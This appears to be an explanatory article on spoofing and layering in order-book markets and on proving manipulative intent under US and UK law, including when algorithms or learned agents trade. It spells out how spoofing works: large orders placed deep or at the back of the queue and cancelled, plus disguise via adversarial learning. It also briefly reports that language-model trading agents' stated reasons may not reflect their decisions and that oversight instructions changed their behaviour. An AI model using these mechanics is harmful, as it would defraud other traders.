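# Proving manipulative intent when algorithms make the trading decisions

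## How order books work and what spoofing is

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places orders they do not want filled, waits for other traders to react, and then cancels the orders. Meanwhile, a smaller order that the trader does want filled, on the other side of the market, trades at a better price than it otherwise would have. Both US and UK law prohibit spoofing.

Spoofing is hard to prove because cancelling an order is ordinary and lawful, and the fastest honest traders cancel nearly all of their orders. A spoofer differs from them in purpose, which an exchange's records do not show directly. Purpose is even harder to prove when software places the orders, as it now does for a large share of them. Some of these programs learned their behaviour in training, so no person wrote down what they should do.

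### The order book

Most futures and shares trade on electronic exchanges that keep an order book, a list of unfilled buy and sell orders arranged by price. A buy order is a bid and a sell order is an offer. Quantities come in lots; in a futures market one lot is one contract. The highest price at which someone will buy is the best bid, the lowest at which someone will sell is the best offer, and traders call the two together the touch. The gap between them is the spread. When a new order meets the price of one already waiting, the two trade at the waiting order's price. If several orders wait at the same price, the usual rule fills the earliest first, so a place near the front of the queue is worth having. (Some markets share a trade out in proportion to order size instead.)

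Traders can see the prices and sizes in the book, except that an iceberg order shows only part of its size. A pension fund with 300 lots to buy might show ten at a time, because sellers would ask for more if they saw a bid for all 300. The fund is hiding real demand, whereas a spoofer displays demand or supply that is not real. CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026), a rule notice from the company that runs four large American futures exchanges, allows iceberg orders in themselves but gives one example of a forbidden use, in which a trader places an iceberg on the bid, then enters larger quantities on the offer to push the price down to it.

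Until an order fills, its owner can change or cancel it. Market makers do this most. They are firms that keep a bid and an offer in the book at the same time and earn the spread when both trade. Their main risk is a stale quote. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that when public news changes an asset's value, every waiting quote is suddenly at the wrong price, and the first trader to reach the exchange can trade against it at the market maker's expense. So a market maker's program withdraws and replaces its quotes whenever a related price moves even slightly. It may also hold orders at several prices to keep its place in each queue, then cancel the ones the market has moved away from. CME Group accepts this practice if nothing else points to a disruptive or misleading purpose. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of spoofing in a US federal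 court, said that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, according to Judge Ripple's opinion upholding the conviction, *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

### A worked example

Suppose a futures contract trades in steps of one cent, and the book shows three prices on each side. The numbers are invented.

| Price | Side | Lots at the start | Lots after the large order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
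| 100.03 | Offer | 40 | 40 |
| 100.02 | Offer | 35 | 535 |
| 100.01 | Best offer | 25 | 25 |
| 100.00 | Best bid | 30 | 30 |
| 99.99 | Bid | 40 | 40 |
| 99.98 | Bid | 50 | 50 |

At the start the visible bids total 120 lots and the offers 100. A common way to condense this into one number is the imbalance:

imbalance = (bids − offers) / (bids + offers)

It runs from −1, when the book holds only offers, to +1, when it holds only bids. Here it is 20/220, or +0.09, so buyers and sellers are nearly balanced.

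The last ten of the 30 lots at the best bid are a spoofer's genuine order to buy at 100.00. The other 20 lots are ahead of it in the queue, and nobody is in a hurry to sell. The spoofer could buy ten lots immediately at 100.01, but instead enters an order to sell 500 lots at 100.02, one cent above the best offer. This order brings total offers to 600 lots and lowers the imbalance to −480/720, or −0.67.

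Although nothing has traded and no news has arrived, other traders have a reason to act, because imbalance helps predict where prices go next. For AstraZeneca shares, *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) plots the imbalance just before a trade against the price move over the following 50 trades and finds a strong, positive, nearly linear relation. At an imbalance of −0.67, a market maker's program therefore cancels its bid for 20 lots at 100.00 and bids at 99.99, which puts the spoofer's ten lots at the front of the queue. Another program, which has ten lots to sell for a client and was set to wait for a buyer at 100.01, now predicts a fall in price and immediately sells at 100.00, filling the spoofer's order.

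The spoofer then cancels the 500 lots. The book holds 110 lots of bids and 100 of offers, the imbalance is back to +0.05, and the apparent selling pressure is gone. Saving one cent a unit on ten lots is trivial, so the scheme is profitable only when repeated. The spoofer can run it in reverse to sell the ten lots at a higher price, and start again. Coscia's program did this tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

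Buyers would have to take the 25 lots at 100.01 and the 35 already waiting at 100.02 before they reached the large order. Those 60 lots protect the spoofer by giving them time to cancel. According to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025), a large order at the best price moves the market, but a program looking for a discount on a big trade may fill it. In practice, spoofers therefore place their orders deeper in the book, where they still have an effect and are less likely to trade.

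The simplest measure of imbalance counts only the lots at the touch, so it misses orders deeper in the book. In the example it is 5/55, again +0.09, with or without the 500-lot order. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) cites several earlier models that use the deeper part of the book to forecast price moves, and its own model calculates imbalance over several price levels, with a weight for each. Fabre and Challet note that the estimated weights do not fall steadily with distance, so an order some way from the touch may move the price more than a nearer one.

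*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) compares two kinds of traders in a simulated market. Some learned from the orders in the book to predict which prices would trade, while others used only their own estimate of the asset's value. A spoofer who kept large buy orders one step behind the best bid misled the first group but could not mislead the second. In many of the simulated markets without a spoofer, however, the traders who learned from the book did better, and their presence made prices more accurate. When traders could choose their strategy again with the spoofer present, fewer learned from the book, but some still did. Spoofing keeps working because the book is too useful for all traders to ignore.

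Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices on one side of the book. If the spoofer had offered 250 lots at 100.02 and another 250 at 100.03, the imbalance would have been the same −0.67, but no single order would have been large enough to stand out. Judge Ripple's illustration uses layering. A trader who wants to buy corn futures at $3.00 when the market is at $3.05 enters large sell orders at $3.04, then $3.03 and so on, until the market seems full of sellers and the price falls.

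### Honest orders that look similar

Several ordinary kinds of order also end in cancellation or are placed in the hope that they will never trade. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. CME Group says a trader may hope that the condition is never met, but must intend the order to trade if it is. A fill-or-kill order must trade in full immediately or the exchange cancels it. Judge Ripple distinguishes both from spoofing because their owners design them to trade under certain conditions, while a spoofer designs the large order to avoid trading. However, CME Group says that even fill-or-kill orders may break its rules if a program sends them at a price or size that guarantees their cancellation.

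Ordinary requoting is harder to distinguish from spoofing. A market maker that cancels an offer at 100.02 because a related contract has just moved sends the exchange the same message as a spoofer. A lopsided pair of orders doesn't prove much either, since a firm may honestly bid for 100 lots and offer ten. Traders also told the US futures regulator that they sometimes order more than they need, to be sure of covering a risk, and cancel the rest once they have enough.

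The same orders as in the invented example could come from a firm that is trading honestly. Suppose one desk really wants to sell 500 lots at 100.02, while another desk at the same firm, for its own reasons, bids for ten lots at 100.00. The ten lots fill, a related market jumps, and the first desk cancels its offer to reconsider the price. The exchange would record the same large sell order, small purchase and cancellation, in the same order and with the same prices and sizes. Nobody could tell from this one episode which firm had done wrong.

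In comments on the CFTC (2013) guidance on disruptive trading, a trade association argued that many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the forbidden ones unless the regulator had to show an intent to manipulate. The CFTC declined to add that requirement. It kept the statute's test, which is whether the trader intended to cancel the order before it traded, and said it would judge each case on the market context and the trader's wider pattern of orders and fills. The association's objection is more persuasive when the evidence is a single sequence of messages than when it is a long record, because an innocent coincidence becomes less believable each time it recurs.

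Measuring effects does not remove the difficulty either. Fabre and Challet ran a detection model over four days of orders on a cryptocurrency exchange and found that 31% of the large orders could have spoofed the market. That figure measures the orders' potential effect on prices, not the share that came from spoofers. A capable spoofer can also disguise the pattern of orders. Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, trained a model to rewrite a spoofer's orders until they resembled a market maker's. The altered orders were smaller, covered a wider range of prices and balanced buying against selling. In the simulation, they still moved prices, but less strongly, and they ran a greater risk of being executed.

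### Three kinds of trader

In the simplest case, a person enters and cancels orders by hand. Whoever judges the conduct has to establish what that person intended when placing each order, based on what the person did, wrote and said.

A rule-based program, such as Coscia's, follows rules that a person wrote. One rule might be to cancel the large sell order if the small buy order fills. An investigator can read that rule and ask why somebody chose it. The program itself has no purpose that a court needs to consider.

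A learned agent is a trading program whose behaviour comes from training, usually by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, such as the order book, its own holdings and the time left to trade. It then places an order, cancels one or waits, and receives a number called the reward, typically the profit or loss since the last step minus costs. Training repeats this many times, often in a simulated market, and adjusts the agent towards actions that bring a higher total reward. The result is a policy, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In many modern agents the policy is a neural network, so it consists of a large set of numbers, and no line in it corresponds to "cancel the large order when the small one fills". The developers chose the reward, the training market and the available actions, but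 not the individual decisions, which they may not be able to predict.

Aldridge describes reinforcement learning as the first stage in automating trading decisions, and agents built on large language models as the second. Older algorithms automated only the execution of those decisions. A language model first learns from a vast body of text and may have had no training in trading. A person gives it a written instruction, such as "sell this position by noon at the best price you can", other software supplies market data, and the model replies with text that the software turns into orders. It is still a learned agent, since nobody wrote its decision rules. But it leaves more written evidence than a bare policy does, because the instructions survive and the model often writes out reasons before it acts. It is uncertain how much those reasons are worth as evidence, because a model's account of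 a decision may not match how it reached it. Aldridge reports experiments in simulated auctions in which instructions about urgency or oversight changed how language-model agents behaved.

### The authorities

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and related contracts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and other securities. Both bring civil cases. The Department of Justice brings criminal charges in either market and has to prove them to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates market conduct and can impose fines and prosecute. Exchanges also police their members under their own rules, such as CME Group's.

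The same trading can lead to penalties from several authorities. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's note on the appeal, *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017), the CFTC required Coscia and his company to pay a $1.4 million penalty and give up $1.4 million in profits, the FCA imposed a penalty of about $900,000, and CME Group added an $800,000 fine and an order to surrender $1.3 million. The Department of Justice then prosecuted Coscia over the same ten weeks of trading, and the court sentenced him to three years in prison.

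## What state of mind each law requires

A jury convicted Coscia of both spoofing and commodities fraud for the same orders. For spoofing, the prosecution had to prove that he meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them, and for fraud, that he meant to deceive other traders for money. His program left little doubt about either, but in a closer case the evidence may support only one charge. Some civil charges require no proof of intent to deceive. The choice of charge therefore determines which state of mind the party bringing the case must prove.

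### The US ban on spoofing

Congress banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The Act amended the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on futures trading, to define spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". The ban took effect in July 2011, a few weeks before Coscia began using his program. A knowing violation is a felony, according to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Cronan and Ellickson, 2018), which the government filed when Coscia asked the Supreme Court to hear his case.

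According to Judge Ripple, the prosecution must prove a "present intent to cancel", meaning that the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. A trader who places a genuine offer and cancels it a tenth of a second later because the market has moved has not spoofed. If the trader planned to cancel from the start but was too slow and ended up selling, that is still illegal. Recklessness is not enough, as the CFTC said in its 2013 guidance, because the statute requires an intent to cancel.

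The spoofing ban differs most from the older charge of price manipulation in that prosecutors do not have to prove that the price moved. For price manipulation, the government has to prove that the accused was able to influence the price, specifically intended to make it artificial, and caused an artificial price. An artificial price is one that ordinary supply and demand would not have produced, so an expert has to work out what the price would otherwise have been. That is close to impossible for a one-cent difference on ten lots, as in the worked example above. *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes Dodd-Frank as relaxing these requirements for spoofing, where an intent to cancel is sufficient. A charge of attempted manipulation also requires no artificial price, but it still requires specific intent.

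The definition is awkward because market makers and other honest traders also place orders with some thought of cancelling them. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, who traded precious metals futures at JPMorgan, used this in their defence. They argued that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel, and that the prosecution had proved at most that they meant to cancel their large orders if the small ones filled.

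Judge Kirsch (2025), in *United States of America v. Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak, and Christopher Jordan*, rejected the argument. The trial judge had already told the jury to look for an unconditional purpose to cancel the whole order, and the jury still convicted. Kirsch also thought the word "unconditional" redundant, because a trader who intends to trade if certain conditions are met does not, at that moment, intend to cancel. A spoofer naturally waits for the genuine order to fill before cancelling the large one, since the scheme exists to get the genuine order filled. The legal question is whether the trader placed the large order to trade it or to shift the market.

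Kirsch's description of the key question includes a purpose of manipulating the market, which goes slightly beyond the statute's definition. The definition requires an intent to cancel but not an intent to mislead anyone. Someone who enters an order only to test a connection, meaning all along to cancel it, fits the words of the definition but not Kirsch's description. In most cases this makes no practical difference, since it is hard to think of a commercial reason for repeatedly placing large orders one is determined not to fill. But a prosecutor who wants to be safe will prove both that the trader meant to cancel and why.

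### Why the vagueness challenge failed

The US Constitution bars criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid, or so open-ended that officials can enforce them as they please. Coscia argued that the spoofing ban had both faults.

On the question of fair notice, Coscia argued that Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to trade usage because it wrongly believed the industry had a settled definition. He concluded that the words in parentheses were only an illustration, and cited a Supreme Court decision that had read a parenthesis in a gambling statute that way. Ripple replied that the gambling parenthesis began with "including", but the one in the spoofing ban does not and reads as a definition. Because Congress had defined the term, he reasoned, it did not matter that the trade had no agreed meaning or that the CFTC had issued no rule. He added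 that Coscia's conduct would have fallen within the ban even if the parenthesis were only an example.

On enforcement, Coscia argued that if high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, prosecutors have no "tangible parameters" for distinguishing his intent from theirs. Ripple answered that a defendant whose conduct is clearly covered by a law cannot complain that the law might be unclear for someone else. Coscia's conduct was clearly covered because he had commissioned a program that cancelled its large orders whenever they were at risk of trading. Even if he could raise the complaint, the intent requirement would defeat it, because prosecutors can charge only people who they believe a jury will find intended to cancel.

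Francisco and colleagues contrasted intent to cancel, for the Supreme Court, with the standards in laws the Court had struck down as vague. Those laws banned "annoying" conduct and loitering "with no apparent purpose", and nobody could say what fact would make a person guilty. Whether a trader intended to cancel an order is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to find out. A law is not vague merely because its application is uncertain at the margins. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

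None of this refutes Coscia's point that a spoofer's records can look like an honest trader's. Under the ruling, that similarity can make spoofing harder to prove, but it is not a valid objection to the law.

### Spoofing as fraud

Prosecutors often charge fraud alongside spoofing, or instead of it, partly because of time limits. The spoofing ban does not cover orders placed before July 2011, and the government has only five years to bring a charge under it. For wire fraud that affects a financial institution, it has ten years, and the maximum sentence is 30 years. Wire fraud is a scheme to defraud that uses interstate electronic communications, as almost any order on an exchange does. The prosecution must prove that the defendant took part in the scheme and intended to defraud. The deception must also be material, meaning capable of influencing its intended targets. Commodities fraud and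 securities fraud, which share a separate section of the criminal code, also require fraudulent intent. Ripple held that the commodities offence does not require a false representation or a material omission.

Wire fraud is hard to apply to spoofing because a spoofer makes no false statement in words. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, precious metals traders at Deutsche Bank, entered their orders by hand between 2008 and 2013 and left them open long enough for others to accept. They argued that these were real offers, which they would have honoured, and that a private intention to cancel could not make them false. Several industry bodies, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Futures Industry Association, filed briefs warning that the government's theory could criminalise legitimate commercial conduct.

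Judge Flaum (2022), in *United States of America v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley*, conceded that a trader who places an order does not certify that they will never cancel it. But the order signals an intent to buy or sell, so a trader who secretly intends the opposite is telling a half-truth. Courts had long treated half-truths as fraud if their purpose was to lead others to act to their own disadvantage. The court found the deception material because spoofers place the orders to influence other traders. Chanu and Vorley also worried that a jury might convict them for mere trickery, but Flaum pointed out that the trial judge's instructions required a scheme to obtain money or property as well as to deceive. The jury had acquitted both men of conspiracy but convicted them on several counts of wire fraud, and the trial judge sentenced each to a year and a day.

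The following year Edward Bases and John Pacilio, formerly of Bank of America Merrill Lynch, argued that they had no fair notice that spoofing was fraud. They said that no prosecutor had called it fraud before Coscia's indictment in 2014, and that Congress would not have needed to ban it in 2010 if the fraud laws already covered it. Judge Brennan (2023), in *USA v. John Pacilio*, answered that criminal statutes often overlap. He also relied on a 1985 precedent in which the same appeal court upheld the fraud convictions of people who traded silver futures without the cash backing that others in the market assumed they had. The court treated that misleading signal as an active misrepresentation, although the traders had no duty to tell anyone how they financed their orders.

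A harder precedent came from the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeal court, which in 2011 upheld the dismissal of manipulation and wire fraud charges against propane traders. They had posted several bids to make demand look stronger and more widespread than it was. The trial judge had reasoned that the bids were not misleading because the traders were willing to go through with every one. Brennan, following Ripple, distinguished the case on the ground that the propane traders had not taken steps to avoid trading their large orders. That distinction is easy to apply to a program with a rule that cancels on a partial fill, but harder to apply to someone who watches a screen, cancels in time and says afterwards that they would have accepted a fill. In such a case, whether there was a fraud at all may depend on evidence that the trader tried to avoid being filled.

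Bases and Pacilio made a related argument about the wording of their indictment, which alleged that each order falsely represented that they "wanted" to trade. They said an order on the exchange implies only that the trader is willing to trade. Brennan held that the difference did not matter, because the question for the jury was fraudulent intent. The jury had convicted Pacilio of wire fraud and commodities fraud but acquitted him of spoofing, and had convicted Bases of wire fraud but acquitted him of commodities fraud. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say which element prosecutors failed to prove. The mixed verdicts show why a prosecutor might want to bring more than one charge.

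Smith and Nowak raised the most ambitious defence in a joint appeal with Christopher Jordan, another former JPMorgan trader, which the Seventh Circuit decided in August 2025. They argued that fraud requires a lie about an essential element of the bargain, such as the price or quality of the goods, and that spoofing misrepresents supply and demand but not the contract itself. In the worked example, the program that sold ten lots at 100.00 received 100.00 for each under a valid contract. The people who traded with a spoofer therefore got "exactly what they paid for", a phrase the defendants took from another appeal court. On this view, spoofing is like bluffing about one's negotiating position, which is not fraud even if the other side would have refused the deal had it known the truth. Appeal courts in several other circuits had accepted the essential-element rule.

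While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A contractor had won two public painting contracts in Philadelphia by saying that he would buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which in fact only passed payments through. The Court upheld his fraud convictions because he had used a material misstatement to trick the state into contracts under which it paid him, whether or not the state suffered a net loss. This made the case easy for Kirsch. He added that the argument would have failed even without *Kousisis*, because a spoofer does not negotiate with one counterparty. The deception passes through the whole market, which makes it more like securities fraud, where the harm is to prices that everyone relies on.

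Under *Kousisis*, fraud does not require that the victim end up worse off, but it still requires a misstatement. The painting contractor in that case had made an express promise, while a spoofer's misstatement is the implied one that Flaum found in the order itself. A fraud charge against a spoofer therefore still depends on reading that implied statement into the order, and on proof that the trader privately intended something else.

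Jordan's separate trial shows that a trader can intend to defraud without believing he is doing wrong. He admitted spoofing, and had told an FBI agent that he wanted to mislead the market and outperform the algorithms, but also that he "did not think what he was doing was wrong". The trial judge excluded that last remark and told the jurors that acting knowingly did not require awareness of breaking the law. Kirsch upheld the exclusion. A mistake about the law is no defence to wire fraud, so the prosecution has to prove what the trader knew and was trying to do, but not that he thought it was wrong. In the case of Bases and Pacilio, the trial judge told the jury that breaking an exchange's rule or a bank's policy does not by itself prove fraud.

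These decisions from *Coscia* to *Smith* all come from the Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago. Other appeals courts are free to disagree about what an order implies, but they cannot return to the essential-element rule.

### US charges that reach recklessness

Dodd-Frank also gave the CFTC a second way to bring civil cases. CFTC Rule 180.1, in force since 2011, prohibits manipulative devices and schemes to defraud in connection with futures and other commodity contracts. It covers reckless as well as intentional conduct and does not require an artificial price. Conduct is reckless under the rule if it falls so far short of ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing. A trader who kept a program running despite obvious signs that its orders were deceiving the market could be liable, even if the CFTC could not prove an intent to cancel any particular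 order.

The CFTC modelled the rule on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which applies to shares and other securities. The securities statutes do not ban spoofing by name, so the SEC relies on general provisions. Rule 10b-5, and the section of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 behind it, prohibit manipulative and deceptive devices. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that negligence is not enough, and the federal appeal courts have since accepted recklessness as sufficient. Section 9(a)(2) of the same Act is narrower. It covers a series of transactions that creates apparent activity or moves the price, and the SEC must prove that the trader's purpose was to induce others to buy or sell.

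### The UK test and the two sellers

The UK's civil law starts from the effect of the orders. The Upper Tribunal's *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez, Poojan Sheth, Diego Urra v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) sets out two versions of that law, because it changed during the period of trading at issue. The three men traded Italian government bond futures at Mizuho International, a bank in London, in June and July 2016. Until 2 July, section 118 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibited orders that gave, or were likely to give, a false or misleading impression of supply, demand or price. From 3 July, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation applied. Its Article 15 prohibits market manipulation, including attempts, and Article 12 defines manipulation in almost the same words as section 118, with "signals" in place of "impression". The UK kept the regulation as domestic law after leaving the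 EU.

Neither definition mentions intention. The signal an order sends is judged objectively, by how the order appears to the market, and the FCA does not have to prove that the trader intended to manipulate the market. The High Court said so in 2015 in a case against Da Vinci Invest, a firm whose traders layered orders in shares. On its own, that might suggest that a UK investigator does not need to examine the trader's state of mind.

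A 2020 judgment shows why that is wrong. The share price of Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits, collapsed in August 2019 after a short seller attacked the company. Burford suspected that spoofers had made the fall worse, and asked the High Court to make the London Stock Exchange reveal who had placed the orders. Counsel argued that the test in Article 12 had no subjective element in such a case. Mr Justice Andrew Baker disagreed, and explained why with an example that the Upper Tribunal quotes at length.

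Two people each offer shares at £10. The first wants to sell at that price, finds no buyer and withdraws the offer because she is not prepared to take less. The second does not intend to sell at £10. He makes the offer to start or deepen a fall in the price, then withdraws it. To an outside observer, they have behaved identically. If guilt depended only on appearance, both would be guilty of manipulation or both innocent, and Baker thought neither answer could be right. Both offers signalled that somebody was willing to sell at £10, but this was true only of the first seller.

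The second seller might say that he never meant to manipulate the market and did not realise his offer would mislead anyone, but Baker held that this is no defence. The seller's intention matters only for deciding whether the offer was what it appeared to be. The FCA must therefore show that he did not mean to sell, but not that he meant to deceive. In practice, this makes the UK civil test close to the American ban on spoofing, which requires intent to cancel, and less demanding than the American test for fraud.

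Baker added that if the market in this example had already dropped well below £10, a seller who would not take less might have seen no point in making the offer. That would count against the offer being genuine, but it would not settle the question. He took the same view of repeatedly placing and cancelling orders, since a seller seeking the best average price in a falling market might do this while intending every order to trade. The High Court of Justice's *Burford Capital Limited -v- London Stock Exchange Group plc* (2020) records in its summary that patterns consistent with both lawful and unlawful trading could not on their own support a finding of manipulation. Burford lost, although it needed only a good arguable case at that stage.

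The regulation does give investigators a list of indicators. One is the extent to which orders change the best bid or offer, or the visible book more generally, and are removed before they trade. Baker pointed out that the authorities must take the list into account and that it is not exhaustive. Investigators can use the indicators to decide where to look, but the indicators do not replace the finding about intention. A supplementary EU regulation refers to orders "with no intention to be executed" when it describes spoofing and layering.

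Article 12 also offers the trader a defence. The trader must establish both that there were legitimate reasons for the order and that the order conformed with an accepted market practice, meaning one that a regulator has formally recognised. A trader who truly wanted to trade should seldom need this defence, because the order did not send a false signal. The three Mizuho traders insisted that they had meant their large orders to trade, but the tribunal did not believe them. Diego Urra and Poojan Sheth said they had used the orders to find hidden demand from other dealers, and Jorge Lopez Gonzalez said he had been hedging in advance of requests he expected from clients.

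### Dishonesty and the UK criminal offence

The UK civil test for market abuse does not require dishonesty. Dishonesty was an issue in the Mizuho case because the FCA also wanted to ban the three men from regulated work for alleged dishonesty and lack of integrity. The test for dishonesty comes from the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Ivey v Genting Casinos*. The tribunal first establishes what the person actually knew or believed about the facts. A genuine belief counts even if it was unreasonable. The tribunal then asks whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest, given what the person knew or believed. The person need not have considered it dishonest, so Jordan's remark to the FBI agent would not have helped him in London either.

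The Upper Tribunal found that all three traders had acted dishonestly and committed market abuse deliberately, and it left their bans in place. It set penalties of £223,400 for Urra and £57,600 for Sheth, both less than the FCA had sought, and £100,000 for Lopez. Shortly before the hearing, the FCA's lawyers had suggested that if the tribunal found abuse without dishonesty, it might have to consider whether the traders had been reckless. The traders objected that the FCA had always accused them of deliberate wrongdoing. Because the tribunal found dishonesty, it did not decide whether the FCA could argue recklessness so late. That uncertainty is a reason to plead recklessness from the start.

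A criminal prosecution must meet a stricter test, set out in section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012. The defendant must have created a false or misleading impression of the market in an investment, or of its price or value, and must have intended to create that impression. The prosecution must also prove one of two things. The first is that the defendant intended the impression to induce somebody to deal or to refrain from dealing. The second is that the defendant knew the impression was false or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was, and either intended a resulting gain or loss or knew that one was likely. Recklessness about falsity can therefore be enough, but only if the defendant meant to create the impression.

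### Standards of proof and penalties

Criminal charges in both countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Regulators' civil cases require only that the allegation be more likely true than not, which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities. The difference matters a good deal because the evidence of intention is usually circumstantial.

On appeal in the United States, Smith and Nowak argued that the evidence against them was equally consistent with innocence. Kirsch replied that a jury does not have to believe an innocent explanation merely because one exists, and that the question on appeal is whether any rational jury could have convicted. Defendants rarely win on that question. The convictions therefore show that the evidence was enough for a jury to infer intent, but another jury could have acquitted on the same evidence. Smith and Nowak's jury reported after a week that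 it was deadlocked, and convicted them only after further instructions from the judge.

The table lists the main charges. The US penalties are the maximums for an individual on each count, and actual spoofing sentences have been far lower.

| Provision | Mental element | Who must prove it | Standard of proof | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US ban on spoofing, criminal | Knowingly placing an order with intent to cancel it before it trades | Department of Justice | Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 years' prison, $1 million fine |
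| US ban on spoofing, civil | Intent to cancel; recklessness is not enough | CFTC | More likely than not | Fine, repayment of profits, trading ban |
| US price manipulation (older test) | Specific intent to create an artificial price | CFTC or Department of Justice | More likely than not (civil); beyond reasonable doubt (criminal) | Civil penalties as above; 10 years' prison if criminal |
| US commodities and securities fraud | Intent to defraud | Department of Justice | Beyond reasonable doubt | 25 years' prison |
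| US wire fraud | Intent to defraud | Department of Justice | Beyond reasonable doubt | 20 years' prison; 30 years and $1 million if it affects a financial institution |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | CFTC | More likely than not | Fine, repayment of profits, trading ban |
| SEC Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness | SEC | More likely than not | Fine, repayment of profits, industry ban |
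| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell | SEC | More likely than not | Fine, repayment of profits, industry ban |
| UK Market Abuse Regulation, Articles 12 and 15 | No intent to manipulate, but intention to trade can decide whether the signal was false | FCA; the trader must prove legitimate reasons | Balance of probabilities | Fine with no upper limit |
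| UK ban from regulated work, where the FCA alleges dishonesty | Actual knowledge or belief, judged by ordinary standards of honesty | FCA | Balance of probabilities | Prohibition order |
| UK Financial Services Act 2012, section 90 | Intent to create the impression, plus intent to induce dealing, or knowledge or recklessness about falsity with gain or loss intended or foreseen | FCA or another public prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 years' prison, unlimited fine |

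## Whose intent counts when a program trades

A program cannot be a defendant, so whoever brings a case has to name a person or a company and connect that defendant's state of mind to the orders the program placed. There are usually several possible defendants, such as the person who commissioned the program, the person who wrote it, the company that owns the account, and the broker that passes the orders to the exchange. They may know very different things about what the program does.

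### The trader who commissions the program

Intent is easiest to prove against the trader who asked for the program. Coscia chose the rule his program used to cancel his large orders. US law also treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as having committed it, so it is no defence that software placed or cancelled the orders.

The intent to cancel must exist when the program places each order, even though the program's owner may be asleep then. Coscia's conviction implies that a standing plan is enough, because he could not have formed a separate intention for each of tens of thousands of orders.

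### The programmer and the software vendor

A programmer who builds a tool for a customer may not share the customer's plan, or even know about it. US prosecutors tested whether they could hold such a programmer criminally liable when they charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose Chicago company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote custom trading software. One customer was Navinder Sarao, who traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London and later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

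Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), a law firm's note on the trial, explains that the charges arose from custom software that helped Sarao spoof more efficiently. The key feature was a "back-of-the-book" function, which kept his large orders last in line to trade. A spoofer's order is safest there because every other order at the same price has to fill first, while the large order still appears in the book at its full size.

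The US Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*, lists one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of spoofing, for trading on or about two days in early 2013. Sarao had done the trading, so the spoofing counts depended on Thakkar having aided and abetted him, and the central question was whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use the software to spoof. To prove conspiracy, prosecutors had to show an agreement between the two men.

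According to Perkins Coie, the defence argued that Thakkar and Sarao had never met in person and that Sarao had said only that he wanted his orders at the back of the book. Thakkar's company received $24,000 for the work and no share of the millions Sarao made. Prosecutors had not charged the programmer who wrote Coscia's software, and had to explain why Thakkar was different.

The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial, on 4 April 2019, because there was no evidence of an agreement. The jury then deadlocked on the other two counts, with ten of the twelve reportedly in favour of acquittal, and the government decided not to try him again. A hung jury sets no precedent, and nobody knows what the ten jurors found lacking. The function was highly suggestive because it made large orders less likely to trade, but it did not convince them that its author knew what it was for. A vendor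 selling a general trading tool would be even harder to prosecute, unless messages or support requests showed that it knew what a particular customer was doing.

Thakkar was not convicted, but the risk to other developers remained. *The Jitesh Thakkar Case*, a column in the trade publication WatersTechnology, points out that the CFTC had also charged him with aiding and abetting, and warns that such cases will discourage people from building financial technology.

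### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

A Singapore contract case also depended on what a programmer knew, although nobody accused him of a crime. B2C2, a market maker, traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with software that one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software based its prices on other traders' orders. Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders.

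In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update them in its own market-making program, which supplied most of the exchange's orders. The program stopped quoting and the order book gradually emptied. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. By then that was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

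Quoine's main defence was mistake. A contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. But two programs had made these contracts overnight, and no human on either side knew about them until later. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake.

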